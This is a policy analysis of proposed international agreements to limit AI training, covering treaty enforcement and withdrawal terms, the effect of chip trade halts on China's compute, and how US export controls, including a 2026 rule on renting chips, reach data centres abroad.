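Members presume denial for any sale to non-members of AI chips or the machines that make them, and even ordinary chips need authorisation if they are made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Members presume approval for chip sales to each other, but not for sales of chipmaking machines, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. The restrictions on non-members are automatic, like the ozone treaty's trade ban, and Scher and colleagues count access to chips among the incentives to join.

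These measures leave a large gap because non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would watch for banned training. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also end these rentals, and even stop non-members from using AI models over the internet.

Taiwan is a harder case, because the agreement needs its foundries, the most important supplier, but China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan follow the chip agreement without joining it, as it already does with nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

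### From a query to the use of force

Any member can start a dispute by notifying another of a concern. The recipient then has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, which the drafters thought too slow for AI.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the agreement's executive council approves it, the host government has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

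Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are meant as a last resort, so except in an emergency, members should first try trade and financial restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate.

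The standard of proof is "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. A definition in both drafts makes this standard easier to meet by requiring members to assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to show the size of a training run but does not have to prove its developers' intent.

The drafts differ most on who judges violations. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. It approves inspections and determines violations by majority vote, and no member has a veto. Scher and colleagues propose a council that begins with only the United States and China and can add members later. This council can act only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the agreement's technical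 body.

Under the consensus rule, Washington and Beijing must both agree before anyone inspects a warehouse, but the article on Protective Actions lets any single member bomb it on credible evidence. The council reviews the attack only afterwards, and an attacker with a seat on the council can block a finding against itself. The 15-seat council could at least condemn an unjustified attack by majority vote.

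### Leaving the agreement

A member of either agreement can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula from older arms control treaties. But during those 12 months, the state must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently unusable. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

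Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. A government that withdraws to build more powerful AI has little reason to give up its chips. They cite North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example.

They therefore list stronger options that their draft does not adopt. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that shut the chips down permanently. Members could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Or members could put their most important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

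### Pausing developers and switching off chips

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty aimed at AI developers. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. This treaty would allow large training runs that pass the audits, while the MIRI drafts forbid all large runs.

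Scholefield and colleagues reviewed other people's proposals and found suggested thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. They also describe a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify whether countries meet AI safety standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Each third state would then have a commercial reason to enforce the rules, since it could lose access to certified markets if its enforcement were lax.

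*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for AI training. It calls for a global registry of chips, checks on who rents large amounts of computing time, and export licences that limit how many chips each buyer can have. The penalties fall mostly on companies. A violator could be fined, lose its right to export, or be cut off from chipmaking machines, design software and parts. Governments could also impose coordinated sanctions.

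Al Ramiah and colleagues' most unusual tool is offline licensing. A chip would carry a fixed allowance of computation and slow down or stop when it ran out, until its owner obtained a new licence. Regulators could refuse renewal if someone had moved the chip to a forbidden country, which would let them punish diversion after delivery. They estimate that a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but well-resourced opponents might tamper with it. Tamper-resistant hardware would take several years and would not cover chips already sold unless engineers could retrofit them.

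### An illustrative ladder

The illustrative ladder below combines parts of these proposals with features of older treaties. No government or organisation has proposed it in this form. It does not include the use of force, and it assumes a council that decides by majority vote, with the accused state excluded from voting.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Third states it depends on | Condition for lifting it |
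|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A mismatch between a state's chip register and sales records, or unexplained power use | Any member | Those whose traders and server makers hold the records | The state accounts for the chips within five days |
| Inspection | Credible information about a particular site, or a poor answer to the query | Council majority | Hosts of data centres that the state's firms own or rent | Inspectors find no undeclared cluster or banned training |
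| Suspension of new chip licences | Refusal of access for 24 hours, or an undeclared cluster | Automatic on the inspectors' report; the council can vote to stop it | Taiwan and South Korea as suppliers; trading hubs that could re-export chips | The state admits inspectors and declares the cluster |
| Halt of chips and chipmaking tools | A banned training run, or chips still hidden after 30 days | Council majority | The same states, plus the Netherlands and Japan for machines, parts and repairs | All known chips are under monitoring and two 90-day registers in a row prove accurate |
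| Loss of remote access | Banned work on rented chips, or continued violation during the halt | Council majority | Every country with large data centres for rent | The banned work has stopped and data centres can identify the real users |
| Wider trade measures | Continued violation despite the earlier steps | Two-thirds of the council; each government then acts under its own law | The state's main trading partners, banks and ports | Inspectors confirm that the violation has ended; members lift measures in stages |

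Suppose a member declares 10,000 H100s, but manufacturers' records suggest that 12,000 reached it through a distributor in another country. Only the distributor's records can show whether the other 2,000 arrived, went elsewhere or never existed. If the distributor's country refuses to hand over those records, the accusation rests on an estimate, and the accused state can plausibly deny it. The ladder therefore depends on third states from its first step, well before anyone asks them to stop trading.

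The steps in the example can also be too slow to stop a training run. At half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 2,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. A state that took the full five days to answer and another day to admit inspectors could finish the run before they arrived. The ladder's later steps can punish the state for that run and make the next one harder, but they can prevent the first run only if the government fears them.

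If licences are suspended automatically, a violator's allies have to win a vote to protect it, as with the Iran snapback. The suspension is also easy to reverse, since it delays deliveries without affecting chips already in use. But a mistaken inspection report would have immediate commercial consequences, so the council would need to hear an appeal quickly.

Cutting off remote access comes after halting chip sales because rented chips stay in someone else's building. Members can see some of what a renting state does and cut it off within minutes, but they cannot recall a delivered chip. For the same reason, it makes sense to restore remote access before hardware sales when members ease the measures. If the violation takes place on rented chips, however, members should cut off access first.

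### Binding countries that never signed

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a country that has not consented to it. Members of an AI agreement therefore could not require a non-member to register its chips, admit inspectors or stop its traders from re-exporting them.

Supporters can reply that the members would only be regulating their own exporters. The ozone treaty's trade ban worked this way. This is a good answer as long as members make nearly all the chips and the machines that produce them. It is weaker for chips already abroad, because a trader in a non-member country could legally sell its stock to the target, and members could respond only by cutting off further supplies to that trader or its whole country.

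Members can promise one another not to retaliate against Protective Actions, but they cannot make that promise for a non-member whose data centre they have destroyed. The UN Charter, which prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI drafts argue that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting earlier. Some governments do claim a right to strike before an imminent attack, but many lawyers would not regard a training run as an attack.

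### Trade halts and WTO law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods. Article XI generally forbids export bans, and Article I requires each member to treat all the others equally. Halting chip exports to a single WTO member would conflict with both rules unless an exception applied.

Article XXI's security exception lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. The action may relate to trade in arms or in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or it may be taken during "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph protects measures that carry out UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, so a chip embargo ordered by the Security Council would have a strong legal basis.

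The United States has long argued that each state decides for itself whether Article XXI applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel ruled on Russian restrictions that had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It held that panels can check objectively whether an emergency exists. The state then has wide freedom to choose its measures, but it must identify its security interests in good faith, and the measures must be plausibly connected to them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified as an emergency.

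Later panels rejected some security defences. In 2020 a panel applied the same wording in the WTO's intellectual property agreement to Saudi Arabia's dispute with Qatar. It accepted measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but saw no plausible security reason for failing to prosecute a pirate channel stealing its broadcasts. In December 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and of a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China", finding that the situations were not serious enough to count as emergencies.

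These rulings make the early steps of a gradual ladder harder to defend, because those steps apply while relations are still fairly normal, when a panel is least likely to find an emergency. A government that suspended chip licences over an unanswered query would have a weaker defence than one that waited for a crisis. The first government could instead argue that the chips indirectly supply the target's military, which is plausible for some buyers but much less so for all the country's hospitals and games studios.

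Parties to an agreement could reduce this risk by seeking a WTO waiver, which formally needs the support of three-quarters of WTO members. A close precedent is the waiver granted in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop trade in diamonds that finance wars. Its participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with outsiders. Cutting off remote access to chips would need a separate legal basis, because renting chips is a service and falls under another WTO agreement, which has a similar security exception.

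Enforcing WTO law is also slow. The organisation's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the ruling by appealing, as the United States did after the 2022 decisions. Large economies can tolerate such disputes more easily than a small trading country, which may fear the target's retaliation whether or not it would win the case.

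### Countermeasures by states that suffered no direct injury

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but that a state may take in response to another state's breach. The rules are usually taken from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. An injured state must first ask the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the violator complies.

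States without a direct injury can demand that a violator stop if the obligation protects a group they belong to or the world as a whole. The Commission left open whether they may also take countermeasures, because it found too little state practice to recognise a clear right. Supporters of such a right point to 2022, when the EU, Japan and other governments that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves. China and many developing countries oppose such sanctions without the Security Council's approval.

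The dispute may not matter much for members of an AI agreement. Under the Commission's articles, all the other parties count as injured if a breach radically changes their position, and the commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. An agreement to limit AI training fits that description because each member limits its training on the understanding that the others will too. Members could also consent to the ladder's penalties when they join, so they would not need to rely on countermeasures against one another.

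Third states outside the agreement have less protection. If members ask a non-member to stop chip shipments and doing so would breach its trade treaty with the target, the non-member can invoke only the disputed right or a security exception. A target that never joined the agreement has not broken it, so members can take only steps that are lawful in any case, such as refusing a sale they had no duty to make.

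### When the violator is a major power

Scher and colleagues propose a two-member council in which the United States and China could each veto inspections of itself or sanctions against itself. To compensate, both countries would run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learns, and each could act alone if it caught the other cheating. The agreement between the two founders therefore rests on mutual deterrence, and the formal ladder applies mainly to other countries.

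The 15-seat council removes the veto, so eight votes could condemn China or the United States. But neither country is likely to join an agreement that lets others send inspectors into its military data centres against its will. If one did join and lost a vote, the majority would still need its cooperation for a halt to chip supplies to work, because China could keep supplying chips from its own factories and American companies design most of the chips that the others would be withholding.

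A major power could also outlast the measures. Its existing chips would keep running during a halt in supplies, and its own factories could replace some of them. Shutdown switches and expiring licences would shorten the time it could hold out, but its government would have to accept them while it still trusted the other members. Putting the data centres abroad avoids the need to build such controls into every chip, but the host country would have to be willing to seize American or Chinese property on its soil when the owner had most reason to threaten it.

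## What a halt in chip trade does to a state's computing power

A halt in chip trade stops a state from legally importing new chips but leaves it with the chips it has installed. Its computing power shrinks only as old chips fail or their owners retire them, and it can grow if domestic factories and smugglers supply enough new ones. Its rivals keep buying chips, however, and within a few years their growth weakens the state's relative position far more than the loss of its own chips does.

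### Stock and flow

A state's stock of compute changes from one year to the next like this:

next year's stock = (1 − yearly loss) × this year's stock + domestic production + diverted imports

The yearly loss is the share of chips that break down or go out of use. Diverted imports are chips that reach the state despite the halt. Remote access adds to what its developers can use:

usable compute = stock + compute rented abroad

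Suppose the target has 100 units of compute and its rivals have 500. The target loses 15% of its chips to failure each year, while the rivals' stock multiplies by 2.5. If the halt is perfect and the target makes no chips, it has 85 units after one year and about 72 after two. By then the rivals have 3,125, so the target's compute has fallen from 20% of theirs to 2.3%. Even if none of its chips had failed, it would have fallen to 3.2%.

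Now suppose smugglers bring in 30 units a year. The target has 115 units after one year and about 128 after two, or 4.1% of its rivals' stock. Its stock grows instead of shrinking, and the ratio is nearly double what it would be without smuggling, but still far below the initial 20%. To stay at 20%, the target would need 165 new units in the first year and more than 410 in the second, so a smuggling network that only maintains its volume meets a smaller share of that need each year.

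### The same calculation for China

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. They rent about 1 million of these abroad, which leaves 1.8 million in China. Half of the computing power in China comes from Chinese chipmakers and the rest from legal and smuggled imports. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the workloads Chinese companies run, gave the same total but relied on even more guesswork. The world's stock is about 20 million, so China has roughly 10% as much as everyone else combined.

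The global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that pace, the stock's annual growth will slow towards the same factor, so 2.5 is a slightly cautious figure for the stock's growth in 2026 and 2027.

Chip lifetimes are more disputed. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the popular three-year limit to a social media post in which an anonymous investor quoted an anonymous Google architect. He points instead to Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 graphics processors. Over 95% of those in its best-cooled section survived three years, and six-year survival ranged from about 60% to over 90%, depending on their position. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* likewise found that reliability depended on how well the machine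 removed heat. Newer chips draw more power, and SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%.

Owners also retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre short of electricity can earn more by using its power for newer chips that do more work per watt. A state that cannot buy newer chips has less reason to switch off its old ones, so a halt tends to lengthen their working lives. A loss of 9% a year therefore fits China's case better than 15%.

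Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expects all Chinese vendors to ship about 2.1 million chips. ChinaTalk's figures imply that the average chip from Huawei's Chinese competitors is about a sixth as powerful as an H100, so 1 million H100-equivalents a year is a reasonable round estimate for national production. Epoch's breakdown by chip type implies that chips needing foreign memory account for about 370,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents. Without that memory, national production might be closer to 500,000 H100-equivalents.

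The table starts from the end of 2025, with Chinese production held constant and legal chip sales completely halted. Such a halt is not far from current conditions. In August 2026 the market research firm TrendForce (2026) called H200 shipments to China highly uncertain and expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market.

| Case | China's compute after two years, in millions of H100-equivalents | Ratio to the rest of the world |
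|---|---|---|
| Starting point, without rented chips | 1.8 | 10% |
| Halt in finished chips | 3.4 | 3.0% |
| Halt in finished chips and foreign memory | 2.4 | 2.2% |
| Halt in finished chips, with 300,000 diverted each year | 4.0 | 3.5% |
| Halt in finished chips, with rentals growing as fast as the world's stock | 9.7 | 8.6% |

China's stock grows in every case because, unlike the target in the simple example, it makes its own chips. The ratio of its stock to the rest of the world's still falls by about two-thirds or more unless it can keep renting. Chip lifetimes make little difference. If China lost 25% of its chips a year, as a four-year life would imply, the ratio after a halt in finished chips would be 2.5% instead of 3.0%. IFP, an American think tank, reached a similar result for new compute alone, estimating that the United States would gain 31 times as much as China in 2026 if it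 banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any.

Rented compute makes the largest difference, but its amount is also the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Network delays between Beijing and Johor matter little if all the chips working on a training run are in the same data centre in Johor, although ChinaTalk cites network delays as a reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use chips abroad for large runs. If rentals stay open and grow with the market, China could have almost twice as much compute abroad as at home after two years.

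### What a sender can halt

A sender can also withhold things other than finished chips. Some of these restrictions work faster, while a few take years to have much effect but then last longer.

| What the sender halts | When the target feels it | Main supplying states |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Within minutes or days | The United States, Malaysia and other countries with large data centres for rent |
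| Finished AI chips | Within weeks or months, as shipments already on their way run out | The United States for designs, Taiwan for manufacturing, and countries that assemble or trade servers |
| Spare parts and servicing | Gradually in data centres; possibly within months in chip factories | The United States and Taiwan for AI servers; the Netherlands, Japan and the United States for chipmaking machines |
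| High-bandwidth memory | When stockpiles run out, about two years in China's case | Mainly South Korea, with some from the United States |
| Chipmaking machines | After several years | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States |

Halting memory supplies reduces how many AI chips the target state can make for itself. According to Epoch, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected memory to become Huawei's bottleneck.

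Huawei has partly designed around the shortage of fast memory. Epoch thinks one version of Huawei's new Ascend 950 uses slower, more plentiful memory. Huawei intends this version for AI models reading a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic, and saves the fast memory for another version that generates the answer. Halting trade in one component can therefore push a designer towards a narrower but still useful product, so counting missing parts overstates the damage.

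The memory shortage should also ease. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it estimates that Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will go from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Chinese factories will then be held back more by the quality of their processors, which depends on the machines that make them.

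Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can compensate by using larger pieces of silicon or more of them, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, and each additional piece makes assembly harder. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that American rules also bar Chinese firms from using foreign foundries for advanced AI chips. A ban on machines alone would achieve much less, because Huawei could order chips from Taiwan.

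A ban on new chipmaking machines, like a ban on new AI chips, does not switch off those already installed. But the machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts, much of which only the manufacturer can supply, so a halt in servicing could reduce a factory's output long before a ban on new machines did. The effect of a servicing halt on AI servers is less clear. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not repair a cluster of smuggled chips, but nobody outside China knows how well other engineers can do it. Owners can also use parts from broken servers to keep the rest running.

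### Buying before the halt

A state that expects a halt can stockpile beforehand. Chinese firms accumulated more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips by Epoch's estimate. Wccftech, a technology news site, reports that Samsung alone shipped 11.4 million stacks to China. Huawei used much of the stockpile in 2025, and Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. The stockpile thus delayed the main effect of the memory controls by more than a year.

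Stockpiled chips fall behind newer generations, and stockpiled components can tie a company to an old design. Most of Huawei's stored Samsung memory does not fit the Ascend 950, so Epoch expects the company to use what remains to make more of the older 910Cs.

Suppose a year's warning lets the target in the earlier example buy 60 more units than it had planned. About 43 of them would still work after two years of a perfect halt, giving the target 116 units instead of 72. Smugglers would have to bring in more than 20 units a year to have the same effect. Buying before the halt is also legal and doesn't require intermediaries willing to risk prison.

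Slow escalation gives the target this kind of warning at every step. Members of an agreement might spend months on queries, inspections and votes while the accused state orders chips. Suspending new licences early would shorten that period, but a government planning a violation can begin buying before the first query. Members could limit this by capping what each state may buy in normal times, or by watching chip registers for purchases that exceed a state's declared needs, though both measures would also restrict honest members.

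The American controls on China gave buyers similar opportunities between one rule and the next. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips, until October 2023, and then about 1.5 million H20s until April 2025. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China bought about 400,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents it legally acquired from foreign companies after the first controls. Demand for AI was rising everywhere in those years, so much of this buying was ordinary growth rather than stockpiling.

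Stockpiling chips has since become harder. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes chip production as a binding limit on how fast the world can add AI compute, because new factories take years to build. A state that wants to double its usual order may have to outbid other customers, and suppliers are more likely to notice the order.

### Compute and capability

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, which is only part of what makes a chip useful. The 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100s, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests because of its fast memory. By memory bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 is 3.2% of Nvidia's, compared with about 1% by arithmetic. Other evidence suggests that the unit overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. According to CFR, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that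 the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, while ChinaTalk's conversion assumes 77%. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. If they halved the computation needed for a given result every year, the 72 units left after two years of a halt could do as much as 289 units at the start. The target would be almost three times as capable as before the halt, but far behind its rivals, who would benefit from better algorithms too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying agreements on AI development, since a fixed limit on training compute permits stronger models each year.

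Even a state with a low ratio can exceed such a limit. In the table's case of a halt in finished chips, China has 3.4 million H100-equivalents. If it used 1% of them for a single training run, at half their peak speed, they could in theory perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI drafts' threshold for a banned run, in about eight hours.

A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to the size of its largest AI project. The leading AI developers use only part of the world's compute, and the rest serves many other companies and purposes. If chip trade halted, a government could concentrate the country's chips on one developer and keep it from falling far behind a foreign competitor for some time. Businesses and consumers would feel the shortage first, through higher prices, slower services and fewer AI products.

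## How one country's rules reach chips abroad

US law can require the owner of a data centre in Johor to apply to the US government before selling its chips or renting them out, even though American officials cannot search the site. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, provided the items are subject to US jurisdiction. BIS has gradually widened that category from goods shipped out of the United States to chips that have never been there.

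### Re-exports and foreign goods with American parts

A re-export is the shipment of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. US controls still apply to goods made in or shipped from the United States, wherever they go next. A factory in Texas can sell a server with eight H100s to a company in Germany without a licence. If the German company then sells the server to a dealer in Kazakhstan, it needs a licence from BIS, even though both companies are foreign. The dealer may need another licence to sell the server to a buyer in the same city, because that counts as a transfer within the country.

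The de minimis rule exempts foreign-made goods if the value of their controlled American parts is a small enough share of the finished product's price. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few, including Iran and North Korea. If a Brazilian manufacturer's $100,000 machine contains $20,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20%, so the manufacturer can ship it to most countries without asking BIS, but not to Iran.

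This allowance does little for sellers of AI servers. A foreign-made AI chip under US control remains under that control after someone builds it into a foreign server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The November 2026 rule also withdraws the allowance from anyone who knows that an American chip inside a foreign product is intended for a prohibited data-centre use.

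### The foreign direct product rule

Taiwanese factories make most AI chips, so origin and American parts are a poor basis for controlling them. BIS relies instead on the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain nothing American. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* quotes the definition of a direct product as "the immediate product (including processes and services)" of the technology or software. A product also qualifies if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of US technology or software.

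Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and orders 10,000 from a Taiwanese foundry. The foundry needs a BIS licence to ship the chips to Shenzhen because it uses American design software and machines, even though no American company takes part in the sale and the chips never pass through the United States. The rule is effective because advanced foundries depend on these tools, and it would not cover a foundry that managed without them.

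In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the technique to chipmaking machines in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Its two new rules cover many foreign-made machines that contain even one American-origin chip, and BIS expects exporters to presume that every machine contains one. Mondaq concluded that the rules affect virtually every chipmaking machine in the world, although one rule restricts only certain machines going to China and similar destinations, and the other restricts only sales involving particular listed factories.

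### The headquarters test

If controls had depended only on destination, a Shenzhen firm could have set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and bought H100s there, because until November 2026 anyone could ship them to an ordinary Malaysian company without a licence. The headquarters test, in force since 17 November 2023, closes this route by extending the licence requirement to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

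Under this test, the Shenzhen firm's Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese. If it orders 100 H100s from a distributor in Kuala Lumpur, the distributor must apply for a license from BIS, which applies a presumption of denial. A Malaysian-owned company in the same building could have bought the same chips without a license at the time.

The AI Diffusion Rule made the status of the headquarters test unclear by moving the requirement for the strongest chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. After BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, exporters began to ask whether the test still applied.

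The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. It confirmed that the test had applied all along and that the pause in enforcement did not cover chips for companies with parents in China or other D:5 countries. "Until further notice", BIS would not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Mondaq advised companies that had read the pause as a broader relaxation to re-examine their recent sales.

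On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that BIS's press release announcing the pause counted as a rule. BIS should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the finding to have little practical effect, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. But exporters had relied for a year on a press release whose scope and legal force were both in doubt.

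### The Entity List and the companies its members own

BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List by name if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company any items BIS specifies, often everything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary office computers. For some listed companies, BIS also applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule.

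BIS did this in October 2023 to the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries now need a licence to send these companies the chips they make for them. If Biren orders a chip too weak to count as a controlled AI chip, a Taiwanese foundry using American equipment can still need a licence to deliver it. BIS also lists companies in third states. Its 140 additions in December 2024 were mostly Chinese but included Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean firms.

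A company on a restricted-party list can open an unlisted subsidiary and buy through it, unless another control applies. On 30 September 2025 BIS tried to prevent this with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The rule adds their holdings together, so if one listed company owns 30% of a Thai server maker and another owns 20%, the Thai company faces the same restrictions as its owners. Mondaq's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through A New "50 Percent" Rule* warns that exporters could be liable even if they did not know who owned the buyer.

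The Affiliates Rule was in force for less than six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), and estimated that this would spare exporters 245 licence applications. Shortly before the year was up, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule returns after that date unless BIS acts again.

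BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects it to the trade truce in which Washington agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing its export restrictions on rare earths, metals needed for many high-tech products. During the suspension, the headquarters test still covers Chinese-controlled subsidiaries that want AI chips. The test may not cover the Thai server maker, which has two large Chinese shareholders but no single Chinese parent.

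### A licence for chips that Chinese companies rent

All these tools concern who buys or receives a chip. Most of the industry assumed that a Chinese company renting one in someone else's data centre does neither. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 directly addresses renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives, or will give, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.

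Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies can use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the H100 at 15,832, which gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent these companies 757 H100s without crossing the threshold, but not 758. Newer chips reach it sooner.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
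| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At 2025 prices, 758 H100s cost about $24 million. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they could in theory perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI treaty drafts, in about 15 days. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the 758-chip threshold notably low, because the Diffusion Rule would have let a company order more than twice as much without a licence. But that allowance covered a customer's purchases, while the new threshold applies only to the computing power that covered companies can use. A data centre with 20,000 H100s stays below it if it rents only 700 of them to covered companies.

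Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between linked data centres, because BIS adds up the centres' capacity. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if they are connected only digitally. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in a linked centre in Indonesia, it has access to about 12.7 million TPP. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, so several Chinese tenants with 300 chips each probably count together.

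The supplier still needs a licence if it has reason to know that an intermediary, such as a Singaporean tenant, is training a model for a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also applies this rule to tenants that provide AI models to Chinese companies. Read literally, this could affect a French developer that trains its model in Malaysia and sells access to a customer in Shanghai, even though the customer doesn't choose the chips.

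The control also applies to chips already delivered. Suppose a Thai operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks and in 2027 rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese games company. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence although no chip has moved. The operator needs the licence even if it had no part in the original import. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

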